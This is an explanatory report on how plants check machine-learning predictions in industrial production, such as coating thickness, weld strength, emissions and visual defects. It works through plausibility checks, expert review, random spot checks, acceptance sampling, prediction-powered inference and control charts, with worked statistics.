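# Expert Review and Spot Checks of AI Predictions in Industrial Production

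## What is predicted, and the three ways people check it

Industrial plants now use machine-learning models to predict values such as the thickness of a coating, the strength of a weld or the concentration of a pollutant in exhaust gas, and to judge whether a part is sound. A *production prediction* is a model output that a plant uses in live operation in place of a measurement, an inspection or an expert's estimate. People and machines act on it by shipping or scrapping a part, changing a control setting or reporting a figure to a regulator. In most cases, nobody finds out the true value for that particular item.

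Plants use three human checks to catch wrong predictions. Staff judge whether a value is believable, an expert investigates the cases that stand out, and a technician measures some items and compares the results with the predictions. How well these checks work depends on the kind of error, what the checker can see and how many items people check.

### Why plants predict instead of measuring

*Virtual metrology* is the practice of predicting a product's measured properties from process and sensor data instead of measuring every item. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) gives the cost and slowness of measurement as the motive. Some measurements also destroy the item. A shear test, for example, finds the load at which a weld fails by breaking it, so a factory can never test the welds it sells. The review *Machine learning for metrology in manufacturing* (Lanza,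 Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure load among the quantities that researchers have predicted from welding data. It also describes a "visibility gap" in which plants physically inspect only a random sample of parts, while the machines usually log process data for all of them. A model trained on the inspected parts can use the process data to predict values for the rest.

Film thickness on a silicon wafer is typical of what these models predict. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) describes a model developed with data from Intel production wafers. It predicts the thickness of each layer from the temperature, pressure, gas flow and lamp power in the deposition chamber, which sensors record ten times a second. The team compared its predictions with measurements at more than ten places on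 each wafer, made by ellipsometry, an optical method based on how a film reflects light. On wafers held back for testing, the predictions accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in thickness, averaged over four layers of one film type, which makes them useful but well short of the accuracy of a measurement.

A prediction from a camera image can be a verdict instead of a number. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) designed a system that looks for printing faults on the bodies of Philips electric shavers: fingerprints, smudges, interrupted print and misplaced print. One model scores how much an image differs from those of good parts. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the shaver. Otherwise, another model names the defect, and a person takes over if that model is uncertain. The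 best classifier named the right defect in 20 of the 24 real test images, but the team has yet to evaluate the complete line.

The third example is the stack, the chimney or duct through which a plant releases its exhaust. A continuous emission monitoring system, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes it, uses analysers to measure pollutants in the exhaust. A predictive system instead calculates their concentration from operating data. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*, had operating data from 57 gas turbines but emission measurements from only one. Their model predicts nitrogen oxides for the other 56 as well.

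### The three checks

A *plausibility check* tests whether a predicted value is believable by comparing it with limits, recent values, physical laws or a second estimate, without anyone measuring the actual value. Software runs most of these checks within limits that engineers set, but an operator can also do one by looking at a trend chart. A check takes moments, so it can be done before the plant releases the product. Often the evidence concerns the inputs more than the prediction. The software that Potts and colleagues built compares each turbine's sensor readings with the range in the training data, and reports a sensor as out of range when more than 5 percent of its readings in a sequence fall outside that range.

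When a prediction fails a plausibility check, a factory can hold the part, measure it, or hand the case to an expert. Under EPA's *Performance Specification 16* (2017), the US test procedure for predictive emission systems, an operator must check the sensors at least daily and may not use predictions made outside the approved range of inputs as proof of compliance. Here the operator withholds the prediction rather than a product, because the gas has already left the stack.

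A *deviation review* is an expert's examination of a prediction flagged as unusual. The reviewer, typically a process engineer or a senior inspector, accepts the value, corrects it or asks for a measurement. The part is held during the review if the line can wait; otherwise the review happens afterwards and the part may have to come back. The reviewer may have the sensor traces, the maintenance log, the machine's recent history and a memory of similar cases, all of which are indirect evidence. An engineer can't see the thickness of a film in a pressure curve, but an inspector can often see a smudge in a photograph of a shaver, so image inspection suits human review better than most settings do. A rejected value leads to a correction or a measurement for that item, and a run of rejections should prompt someone to check the model.

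A *measurement comparison* checks the prediction against a *reference measurement* of the same item, meaning a measurement that people trust enough to judge the prediction by. A technician or a laboratory usually takes the measurement, which gives the checker direct evidence. If measuring is slow, however, the result may arrive after the product has moved to the next step or left the building, unless the plant holds the product until then. A failed comparison has wider consequences than a failed plausibility check because it casts doubt on every prediction since the last comparison that passed. The plant then usually recalibrates or retrains the model and traces the affected parts. EPA requires a periodic audit, quarterly at first, of at least three half-hour comparisons, normally with a portable analyser. At concentrations above 100 parts per million, the average prediction must be within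 10 percent of the average measurement, and a system that fails must be certified again.

The reference measurement is also uncertain, and Han and colleagues note that at near-atomic dimensions this uncertainty can be about as large as the variation in the process. A small disagreement between prediction and reference may therefore come from the instrument. Lanza and colleagues add that most machine-learning models are trained as if their measurements were free of error, so any fault in the instrument can pass into the model and go unnoticed when predictions are checked against the same instrument.

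### Everything, the flagged cases, or a random sample

Choosing which items to check is a separate decision from choosing which check to use. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts the coating thickness of 10,000 parts a day on a coating line. The coating should be 50 micrometres thick, and a prediction is wrong if it misses the true thickness by more than 5 micrometres, the *tolerance*. The *error rate*, the share of predictions that are wrong, is 0.5 percent, or 50 parts a day. Staff check 50 parts a day. On a real line, nobody would know the error rate, and one reason to check is to find it out.

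People can't review every part here. At 30 seconds a part, 10,000 parts take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a full shift, while 50 parts take 25 minutes. Software can run a plausibility check on every part, and plants that say they check everything may well mean this.

Reviewing flagged cases focuses the 25 minutes where problems seem most likely, but the expert sees only those cases. In the shaver design, a defect that the anomaly detector scores as normal never reaches a person. The plant also cannot estimate its overall error rate from the flagged cases alone, because they are not a representative sample.

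A *spot check* examines a sample, chosen at random unless stated otherwise. Every part has the same chance of selection, including those that look ordinary, so the sample gives a fair picture of the day's output. It is a poor way to catch individual errors. If there are 50 errors among 10,000 parts a day, a daily random sample of 50 parts will contain one error about every four days on average. Any way of selecting parts can be combined with any type of check. A plant can measure its flagged parts, or have an expert look over a random sample without measuring anything, and "we do spot checks" could mean either.

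### Four outcomes

A check of a prediction has four possible outcomes. If the prediction is wrong, the check either flags it (a *caught error*) or lets it through. A wrong prediction that passes every check and then leads to action is an *escape*. If the prediction is right, the check either flags it (a *false alarm*) or passes it (a *correct pass*). Two rates describe how good a check is. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong predictions it flags among those it examines, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct predictions it flags.

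Suppose the coating line runs an automatic plausibility check on all 10,000 parts, with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The line and both rates are invented.

| | Prediction wrong (50 parts) | Prediction correct (9,950 parts) |
|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 40 caught errors | 199 false alarms |
| Check passes it | 10 escapes | 9,751 correct passes |

Despite rates that look respectable, five out of six flags are false alarms, because correct predictions are much more common than wrong ones. There are 239 flags, but staff check only 50 parts. If they choose those 50 at random from the flagged parts, they will find about eight wrong predictions, far more than in a random sample of all parts, but most of the flagged errors will go unchecked.

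A plant can make the system flag more or fewer items, but either change has drawbacks. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) warns that too many false rejects reduce both efficiency and operators' confidence in the system, and that filtering alarms too aggressively may suppress genuine defects. Even a flagged error can become an escape if the reviewer passes it. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output, or to overlook what it fails to flag, despite available evidence against it.

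False alarms are easy to confuse with wrong predictions. The camera system makes a wrong prediction when it rejects a good shaver or accepts a bad one. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues call these errors a false reject and a false accept, and note that a false reject wastes a product, while a false accept may let a defect continue down the line. A false alarm, as the term is used for checks, occurs when the prediction was right but the checker doubted it. For example, if the coating line produces a part with only 30 micrometres of paint and the model predicts 30, a plausibility check will probably flag the value. The flag is a false alarm about the model, but it is still useful to the plant because the part is bad.

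### Five kinds of error

The 50 wrong predictions on the coating line could be of very different sorts, and the total does not reveal which.

A *gross isolated error* is a single value that is far off, such as 500 micrometres after a sensor drops out for a second. A *rare moderate error* is also a one-off, but the value looks ordinary, so the error can't be spotted from the number alone. For example, the model predicts 50 and the part has 43, which is outside the tolerance.

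*Constant bias* shifts every prediction by the same amount in the same direction. If the model always reads 3 micrometres too high, the bias alone puts no prediction outside the tolerance, so the error rate may barely change, even though every part on the line has a thinner coating than recorded. The bias shows up only in the average of many differences between predictions and reference measurements. EPA's bias test, for systems that must show continual compliance, uses this average. The tester calculates the mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $S_d$ of the differences between paired measurements and predictions. If $\bar{d}$ is larger than $t_{0.025}\,S_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $t_{0.025}$ comes from a statistical table, chance is a poor explanation, and the operator must multiply future predictions by a correction factor. With nine pairs, the mean difference has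 to exceed about three quarters of the standard deviation.

*Drift* is a change over time in the process, sensors or materials that makes a model less accurate. A worn nozzle might add 0.1 micrometres of error each day, too little for anyone to notice from one day to the next but enough to use up a 5-micrometre tolerance in 50 days. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study with Samsung Electronics, attributes gradual drift to ageing equipment and abrupt shifts to process adjustments, maintenance and changes in sensor calibration. A plant cannot assume that drift will be mild, or that it will occur at all. In one of the study's two sets of wafer data, the typical error of a fixed linear model was 0.17 on the test wafers and 1.30 on later wafers. In the other, it rose only from 1.09 to 1.14, though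 the model had been poor from the start.

The last kind is *error on conditions new to the model*, such as a new paint supplier, a new part shape, or a defect nobody has photographed. The model may then be wrong about a whole batch without any sign of error. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that a classifier with few training examples can confidently label an unfamiliar defect as a known type. They propose sending uncertain cases to a person, which works only if the uncertainty estimate rises for such defects. In their trial with two defect types, one of their methods estimated the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned as 0.00 in every configuration. They attribute this to the method and the tiny test set, and do not claim that the model had no such gaps.

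Potts and colleagues had more encouraging results on this point. Their model's prediction intervals were nearly eight times as wide on turbines without emission measurements as on the measured one, even for operating conditions that resembled the training data. But the software still put about 45 percent of the sequences it assessed from the unmeasured turbines in its highest trust category. The thresholds for these ratings come from a single turbine, and nobody can check whether the ratings are right without emission measurements on the other 56.

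## What a random spot check can prove

A random sample lets a plant check its predictions without relying on the model's own confidence ratings, but it detects some kinds of error better than others. On the coating line, 50 random measurements a day can easily miss rare wrong predictions, but within a day they will usually reveal a bias that affects every part, even if the bias is only a tenth of the tolerance.

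### The chance of catching a rare error

Let $p$ be the error rate and $n$ the number of parts in the sample. A part chosen at random has a correct prediction with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ predictions are correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong prediction is therefore $1-(1-p)^n$. This formula is exact only for an unlimited supply of parts, but that makes little difference when sampling 50 parts out of 10,000.

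With an error rate of $p=0.005$ and a daily sample of $n=50$ parts, technicians have a 22 percent chance of finding at least one error on a given day. On average they find the first after about 4.5 days, and by then the model has made about 225 wrong predictions. About one time in ten, they find no error in the first nine days. Finding one error does nothing about the other 224 parts unless the plant has held them or can trace them. For a 95 percent chance of finding an error on any given day, technicians would have to measure 598 parts.

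All this assumes that a measurement always exposes a wrong prediction. If a reviewer looks at the parts instead and recognises a share $D$ of the errors, $pD$ replaces $p$. With $D=0.7$, the daily chance of detection falls to 16 percent, and the average wait grows to about six days and more than 300 wrong predictions. The 70 percent is an assumption here, but the figure is familiar in drug manufacturing. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide to inspecting injectable medicines, counts detection of a visible particle as reliable when its probability is at least 70 percent.

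### What a clean record supports

A plant that finds no errors in its sample can estimate an upper limit on the error rate. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below $p_0$, it needs a sample large enough that, if the rate were $p_0$, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 5 percent. This requires $(1-p_0)^n \le 0.05$, or $n \ge \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p_0)$. Since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and $\ln(1-p_0) \approx -p_0$ when $p_0$ is small, $n$ must be at least about $3/p_0$. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Equivalently, $n$ checks with no errors support the claim that the error rate is below about $3/n$.

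If one day's 50 measurements find no errors, they support an upper limit of about 6 percent on the error rate, or 600 wrong predictions a day. To claim a rate below 0.1 percent, the plant needs 2,995 checks without an error, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. If the checks are done by a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors, the plant needs 4,279, which takes 86 days. The error rate must also stay the same during this period. If engineers retrain the model on day 30, the first 30 days of checks are evidence only about the old model.

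Even a line with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 2,995 checks without an error. To allow for one error, a plant needs about 4,740 checks. It can't restart the count after every error and report the first clean run, because with enough attempts it would eventually get one at almost any error rate.

### Why the same sample is good at finding a bias

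A small spot check can reveal a constant bias if the plant averages the differences between prediction and measurement instead of counting errors. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. The mean of $n$ differences has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$ micrometres, which is 0.14 micrometres for 50 parts. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.28 micrometres either way. A constant bias of 3 micrometres is more than ten times that margin. Even five measurements would reveal it, since their mean is accurate to within about 1.2 micrometres.

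| Fault in the predictions | Chance that one day's 50 measurements reveal it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent wrong by more than the tolerance | 5 percent |
| 0.5 percent wrong by more than the tolerance | 22 percent |
| All shifted by 0.28 micrometres | about 50 percent |
| All shifted by 0.5 micrometres | more than 90 percent |
| All shifted by 3 micrometres | practically certain |

A random check of 50 parts detects a constant bias more easily than a rare error because every measurement carries some information about the bias, while most samples of 50 contain no parts with the rare error. Averaging doesn't help with rare errors either. If 0.5 percent of predictions are 7 micrometres too high, they raise the mean difference by only 0.035 micrometres, and it would take nearly 4,000 measurements to distinguish that from zero.

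Steady drift is almost as easy to find as a constant bias. The worn nozzle's error reaches 0.5 micrometres after five days, and that day's sample will probably show it, long before the drift uses up the tolerance. A healthy line will also fall outside a 95 percent interval about one day in 20, causing a false alarm, so a plant that tests every day may prefer a limit of three standard errors, or 0.42 micrometres, which a healthy line crosses less than one day in 200.

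The average can still fail to reveal two kinds of bias. One is a bias in the gauge, because more measurements with the same instrument only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The other is a bias in part of the output. If one part shape in ten has a 3-micrometre bias, the overall mean moves by only 0.3 micrometres, close to the limit of what 50 measurements can show. About five of the 50 parts will have that shape, and averaging them separately is usually enough to reveal the bias.

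### When the reviewer makes mistakes

If people judge the sampled parts by eye, their mistakes distort the estimated error rate. When the true error rate is $p$, a reviewer with detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$ flags, on average, a share $q = pD + (1-p)F$ of the sample. With a true error rate of 0.5 percent, a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, the reviewer would flag 2.34 percent of the sample. The model would appear to make almost five times as many errors as it does, and 85 percent of the flags would be false alarms.

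Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction $p = (q-F)/(D-F)$, which recovers the 0.5 percent exactly. In practice, the correction requires a very precise value of $F$. If the plant estimates $F$ at 1.5 percent when it is really 2 percent, the corrected error rate is 1.2 percent. If the plant estimates 2.5 percent, the corrected rate is negative.

Plants can estimate $D$ and $F$ by giving reviewers a test kit, a set of items whose true condition is known. *Visual Inspection of Injectable Products* (Shabushnig, 2022) describes typical kits for injectable medicines as 300 to 500 units with 30 to 50 defects, and recommends that inspectors wrongly reject no more than 5 percent of the good units. With 450 good units, a plant could estimate a false-alarm rate of 2 percent only to within about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than twice the error rate it is trying to estimate on the coating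 line. With 50 defects, it could estimate a detection rate of 70 percent to within about 13 points, assuming that people inspect as carefully on an ordinary shift as in a test.

Measuring every part that the reviewer flags is much better, because it removes the false alarms. Only the missed errors then need a correction, which is division by $D$. The figure of 4,279 clean checks assumes that the plant measures every flagged part. Otherwise, a reviewer with a 2 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 86 false flags in that many checks, and no model could earn a clean record.

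### Acceptance sampling

In *acceptance sampling*, which manufacturers used long before they had machine learning, an inspector decides whether to accept a whole batch, or *lot*, from a random sample. A sampling plan sets a sample size $n$ and an acceptance number $c$, and the lot passes if the sample contains at most $c$ bad items. A plant can apply this to a model by treating a day's predictions as the lot and each wrong prediction as a bad item.

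The US military developed standard sampling plans during the Second World War because it could not inspect all its munitions, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. The American ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and the international ISO 2859-1 are widely used descendants of those plans. Users look up a plan by lot size and *acceptance quality limit* (AQL), which ISO describes as the maximum average percentage of defective items considered acceptable.

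If a process produces bad items at rate $p$, a lot passes with probability $P_a=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$. Plotting $P_a$ against $p$ gives the plan's *operating characteristic curve*, which shows how well it separates good lots from bad. For lots of 151 to 280 items and an AQL of 1 percent, the American standard prescribes a sample of 50 with one bad item allowed, or 80 with one allowed when inspection is tightened. The formula gives these chances of acceptance:

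| True share of bad items | Normal plan (50 items, 1 allowed) | Tightened plan (80 items, 1 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 97 percent | 94 percent |
| 1 percent | 91 percent | 81 percent |
| 3 percent | 56 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 percent | 28 percent | 9 percent |
| 8 percent | 8 percent | 1 percent |

Under the normal plan with an AQL of 1 percent, a lot with 3 percent bad items still has a 56 percent chance of acceptance, as the table shows. The AQL is therefore not an upper limit on the share of bad items in each accepted lot, though people often read it as one. The table's figures also assume an inspector who makes no mistakes. If the inspector recognised only 70 percent of bad items, a 3 percent lot would look like a 2.1 percent lot, and its chance of acceptance would rise to 72 percent.

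Sampling plans that distinguish good lots from bad ones more reliably need larger samples. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a buyer who receives lots of 500 items and wants to accept those with 5 percent bad items 95 percent of the time, but those with 15 percent only 20 percent of the time. This requires a sample of 51 items. If the buyer instead wants to accept lots with 8 percent bad items only 20 percent of the time, the sample grows to 226, nearly half the lot.

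Much of the protection in the standards comes from their switching rules. After poor results, inspectors move to a tightened plan or stop accepting lots by sample; after a run of good ones, they may inspect less. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a simpler scheme in which the inspector always takes 20 items and allows one bad item, or none if the previous lot was rejected. Under this scheme, a supplier whose lots contain 2 percent bad items gets about 92 percent of its lots accepted, and a supplier at 8 percent gets 28 percent accepted. Without the switching, the second supplier would get 52 percent accepted. A plant that copies a sample size from the tables but ignores the switching rules loses this protection.

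ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the international standard, is intended for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process, not for a single lot from a newly installed model. The new edition also replaces the ready-made curves for each plan with instructions for constructing them, so users who want to know what their plan would let through now have to work it out themselves.

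#### A hand-checked sample after automated inspection

Makers of injectable medicines use acceptance sampling much like a spot check of a model. A machine or a person inspects every container for particles, cracks and other defects. Inspectors then draw a random sample from the containers that passed and examine it by hand. *Visible Particulates in Injections*, a chapter of the US pharmacopeia, sets an AQL of 0.65 percent for this sample. Posset and colleagues list the same limit for major defects and 4.0 percent for minor ones, with no critical defects allowed in the sample. If a batch fails, they recommend inspecting all of it again and then drawing a second sample with a tighter limit.

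The pharmacopeia calls a batch that passes the test "essentially free" of visible particles, but some of its containers may well hold particles. Shabushnig puts the typical *unacceptable quality limit*, the defect rate at which a batch still has about a 10 percent chance of passing, at 2.3 to 3.3 percent, about 3.5 to 5 times the AQL.

For medicines that have already been shipped, the pharmacopeia's test is much weaker. Inspectors examine 20 units, and the batch passes only if they find no particles. Shabushnig gives an unacceptable quality limit of 10.9 percent for this plan, and a batch with particles in 3.4 percent of its units would pass half the time. Posset and colleagues advise against such zero-defect plans for non-critical defects because inspection is probabilistic. Their advice is reasonable, since a plan this small will often pass a poor batch and occasionally fail a good one.

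*Inspection of Injectable Products for Visible Particulates* (2021), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, asks manufacturers to work out the operating characteristic curve and the unacceptable limit for each class of defect. It adds that meeting the acceptance criteria is not enough to comply with manufacturing rules. For example, a particle from outside the process can suggest contamination even when the sample passes.

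Posset and colleagues also propose using the trend in these samples to check the inspection machine continuously. The idea is sensible, but the trend would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose 2 percent of incoming containers are defective and the machine catches 90 percent of them, so that about 0.2 percent of accepted containers are defective. If a camera slips and the machine catches only 80 percent, that figure doubles to 0.4 percent, but a sample of 50 with one defect allowed would still pass more than 98 percent of batches. Even a perfect inspector would go from finding about one defect in ten batches to one in five, and would need dozens of batches to be sure of the change. The result also depends on the incoming product, so an improvement upstream could hide the fact that the machine is getting worse. And because the sample contains only accepted containers, it can't show how many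 good ones the machine rejects.

Posset and colleagues recommend running a kit of known defects through the machine before and after each batch to get faster warning. This tests the machine directly, but only on defects that someone thought to include.

### What breaks the arithmetic

Every calculation so far assumes that each part is equally likely to be selected. A technician who takes 50 parts from the nearest rack at the start of the shift has a *convenience sample*. If a nozzle tends to clog late in the day, this sample will miss the affected parts, and taking 500 parts from the same rack would not help.

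Foreseeable checks cause a similar problem. If operators know that a technician measures the first part after each break, they may clean the sensors or slow the line just before it, even without meaning to deceive anyone. The measurements are accurate, but they describe parts that people expected to be checked. When good suppliers earn the right to have some lots skipped, the 2026 ISO standard guards against this problem with mandatory procedures for choosing at random which lots to inspect. A plant can also have software pick parts at random after the model has made its predictions.

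Whether clustered errors matter depends on how the sample is drawn. Suppose all 50 of the day's errors fall in one unbroken run. A sample of 50 parts chosen at random from the whole day still has a 22 percent chance of including at least one error, the same as if the errors were spread out. If the technician instead measures 50 consecutive parts from a random starting point, the chance of hitting the run is about 1 percent. Clustering can also make the estimate of the average difference less precise. If parts on the same rack share the same error, measuring ten parts from each of five racks may give little more information than five independent measurements.

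The rule of three is also unreliable when errors cluster over longer periods. A model might be perfect on most days but wrong on 5 percent of parts on a bad day, perhaps when a certain batch of paint arrives. A daily random sample of 50 parts would include at least one error on 92 percent of bad days. But after 60 clean days, bad days could still make up about 5 percent of the total, because the sample covers only 60 days. The average error rate could then be as high as 0.26 percent, although the rule of three applied to the 3,000 clean checks would put it below 0.1 percent.

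### Getting more from few measurements

The plant also has thousands of predictions for parts that nobody measured. They may be biased, so it can't simply treat them as measurements, but it can use the measured parts to correct them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. To estimate the average thickness of a day's output, the plant takes the average of all $N$ predictions $f_i$ and adds the average difference between the measured value $y_j$ and the prediction on the $n$ measured parts:

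$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$

If every prediction is 3 micrometres too high, the second term is about $-3$ and cancels the bias. The method makes no assumptions about the model. The interval extends $1.96\sqrt{\sigma_f^2/N+\sigma_d^2/n}$ on either side of the estimate, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the predictions and $\sigma_d$ that of the differences. Suppose the thickness of the parts has a standard deviation of 3 micrometres, while that of the differences is still 1. The plant would know the average thickness to within 0.83 micrometres from 50 measurements alone, and to within 0.28 if it added the predictions. Technicians would have to measure more than 400 parts to get the same precision without the predictions.

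The measured parts must still be a random sample, and the model must not have been trained on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train the model and to correct it makes the prediction errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. A plant that trains its model on every measurement would have this problem, so it should keep some measurements out of training.

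Bad predictions do not make the method invalid, but if the differences vary more than the thickness itself, the original formula gives a wider interval than the measurements alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the predictions by a factor $\lambda$ estimated from the data. A $\lambda$ of 0 leaves the predictions out, and a $\lambda$ of 1 gives the original formula.

Rare errors remain difficult even with these methods. The plant could treat the flags from its plausibility check as predicted errors and correct them with 50 measurements. But in the coating example five out of six flags are false alarms, so the original formula would give an interval about twice as wide as measurement alone. The best choice of $\lambda$ would narrow the interval only as much as about seven extra measurements would.

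Changing which parts to measure helps more. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026), a paper from Amazon, addresses models with very low error rates when only a few outputs can be checked. The method divides the outputs into groups, samples the more suspicious ones more heavily, and weights the results to keep the overall estimate unbiased. Marsigli proves that under mild conditions this gives a smaller average squared error than either stratification or importance sampling alone. The gains were consistent in experiments, though a very poor guess about where the errors lie can limit them.

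In a simplified version on the coating line, the plant would measure 25 random parts from the 239 flagged ones and 25 from the 9,761 others, then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the output. The sample would almost certainly contain a wrong prediction, whereas a plain random sample of 50 would have a 22 percent chance. The estimate of the overall error rate would be about as precise as one from 118 random measurements. The sample would probably still miss all ten errors that the plausibility check missed, because 25 measurements among the unflagged parts have only a 2.5 percent chance of finding one.

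Plants check continually, which also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, repeated every day for 60 days, has about a 95 percent chance of giving at least one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds on an earlier method whose error bounds hold however often staff look at the results. The earlier method needed a true label, meaning a verified correct answer, for each case it used. The new one combines a small number of true labels with many synthetic ones, and raises an alarm when the model's average risk since monitoring began exceeds a threshold. In the paper's experiments, it was faster and more accurate than methods that use only true labels or no true labels. Because the average goes back to the start of monitoring, months of good results can delay the alarm when a factory's model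 suddenly gets worse.

All these methods have mathematical guarantees, but there is little sign that people who run models use them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry sources, found that monitoring with limited labels made up only 0.8 percent of the goals it catalogued, and both sources behind that figure were academic. A later review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), looked at how people evaluate monitoring methods in general. The most common evidence was a claim of production use with no formal evaluation, usually on the website of a company selling a monitoring tool.

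## What plausibility limits and expert judgement can detect in principle

On the coating line, plausibility checks and expert reviewers cannot compare the prediction with the true thickness of a part, because that thickness is not available to them. They can detect a wrong prediction only if it conflicts with other information from the plant, such as earlier values, sensor readings or the amount of paint used.

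### Four forms of plausibility check

Automatic weather stations report every minute with nobody there to look at the readings. Zahumenský (2004), in *Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures for Data from Automatic Weather Stations*, proposed automatic checks for these sensor readings. The same checks work on a model's predictions.

The simplest check uses *fixed limits*. For example, software marks an air temperature as erroneous if it falls outside the range of −80 to +60 °C. Such limits catch gross isolated errors, like a predicted coating thickness of 500 micrometres. They miss every error that stays inside the range, such as a thermometer reading of 25 °C on a 15 °C day. Narrower limits catch more errors but also flag more unusual values that are correct.

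A second check limits the *change from the last value*. In Zahumenský's proposal, an air temperature fails if it differs by more than 3 °C from the reading a minute earlier. This catches sudden jumps, even when both values are within the fixed limits, but it misses slow drift. The worn nozzle on the coating line adds 0.1 micrometres a day, which no limit on the change between neighbouring parts could detect. If a sensor jumps to a wrong level and stays there, only the first wrong value fails, because each later value is close to the one before it.

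A limit on the jump between neighbouring values works best when those values are closely related, as temperatures a minute apart are. Coating thickness, by contrast, may vary independently from part to part. If its standard deviation is 3 micrometres, the difference between two neighbouring parts has a standard deviation of about 4.2 micrometres, so a limit of three standard deviations would have to allow jumps of nearly 13 micrometres.

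Too little change can also indicate a fault. Zahumenský would flag an air temperature that has changed by less than 0.1 °C in an hour, since the sensor may be stuck. A stuck sensor is harder to notice in the output of a model with 20 inputs, because the prediction still changes with the other 19. Zahumenský also recommends this test, combined with the standard deviation of recent values, for detecting long-term drift. That seems optimistic, since a drifting sensor can still respond normally from minute to minute.

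A *mass balance* checks that what enters a process either leaves it or accumulates inside. An *energy balance* does the same with heat or power. On the coating line, the plant could weigh the paint tank and compare the paint used with the amount needed for the predicted thicknesses. If every prediction is 3 micrometres too high, the calculated amount will be 6 percent more than the line used, which a balance accurate to 2 percent would show. The balance would not reveal 50 parts that are each 7 micrometres off, because they change the total by only 0.07 percent. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, and paint lost through a leak could look like a fault in the model.

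Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024), in *Flow Fusion*, describe a more elaborate balance that their company, Solution Seeker, developed for a Norwegian oil field. A physical meter, a physics-based simulation and a machine-learning model each estimate the oil flow from every well. The software looks for flows $x_i$ that satisfy the mass balance and stay as close as possible to the estimates $y_i$, by minimising $\sum_i (y_i-x_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty of each estimate. It then divides each adjustment $y_i-x_i$ by the adjustment's standard deviation and flags the estimate if the result is too large.

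In spring 2021, the simulation for one well repeatedly showed no flow although the well was open and producing. The software's test flagged the simulation, but also the two correct estimates. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. If three equally uncertain estimates are 100, 98 and 0, the best compromise is 66, which is far from all of them. The test had found the right well, but the engineers needed additional rules to identify the faulty estimate. Sjulstad and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is known for producing many false alarms. With 30 estimates a day and a 5 percent limit on each, a healthy field would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms a day.

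A balance can check a value only if the plant has enough other measurements to calculate that value independently. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) gives the example of a small flow network with three metered streams. The balance connects two of the meters, and combining their readings makes both estimates more accurate. The third stream joins unmeasured flows, so the balance does not improve its estimate, and an error in its reading would not show up as an imbalance.

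The last type of check tests the *agreement between related quantities*. The dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, can't be higher than the air temperature. Rain from a cloudless sky is also suspicious, and Zahumenský marks both the rain and the cloud reading as suspect because either could be wrong. This type of check catches an error that affects only one of the quantities. If two thermometers both read 5 degrees too high, their readings still agree. Some virtual metrology systems apply the same idea to models. A reliance index measures how closely two models agree, and a similarity index measures how closely the inputs resemble the training data.

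### Wrong values that look normal

Suppose the coating line's predictions normally average 50 micrometres with a standard deviation of 3, and the plant sets its limits three standard deviations either side, at 41 and 59. On a normal day, 27 of 10,000 predictions (0.27 percent) fall outside the limits. Then the model starts predicting 3 micrometres too high on every part. The upper limit is now only two standard deviations above the average, so the check flags about 228 predictions a day (2.3 percent) and passes the other 97.7 percent, which have the same 3-micrometre bias.

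A plant can do better by adding up small deviations. In a *cumulative sum* chart, software expresses each value as a number of standard deviations above normal, subtracts one half, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. A second total does the same for values below normal. An alarm sounds when either total exceeds 5. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares this chart with ordinary three-standard-deviation limits:

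| Shift in the average, in standard deviations | Values until the limits flag one, on average | Values until the cumulative sum raises an alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

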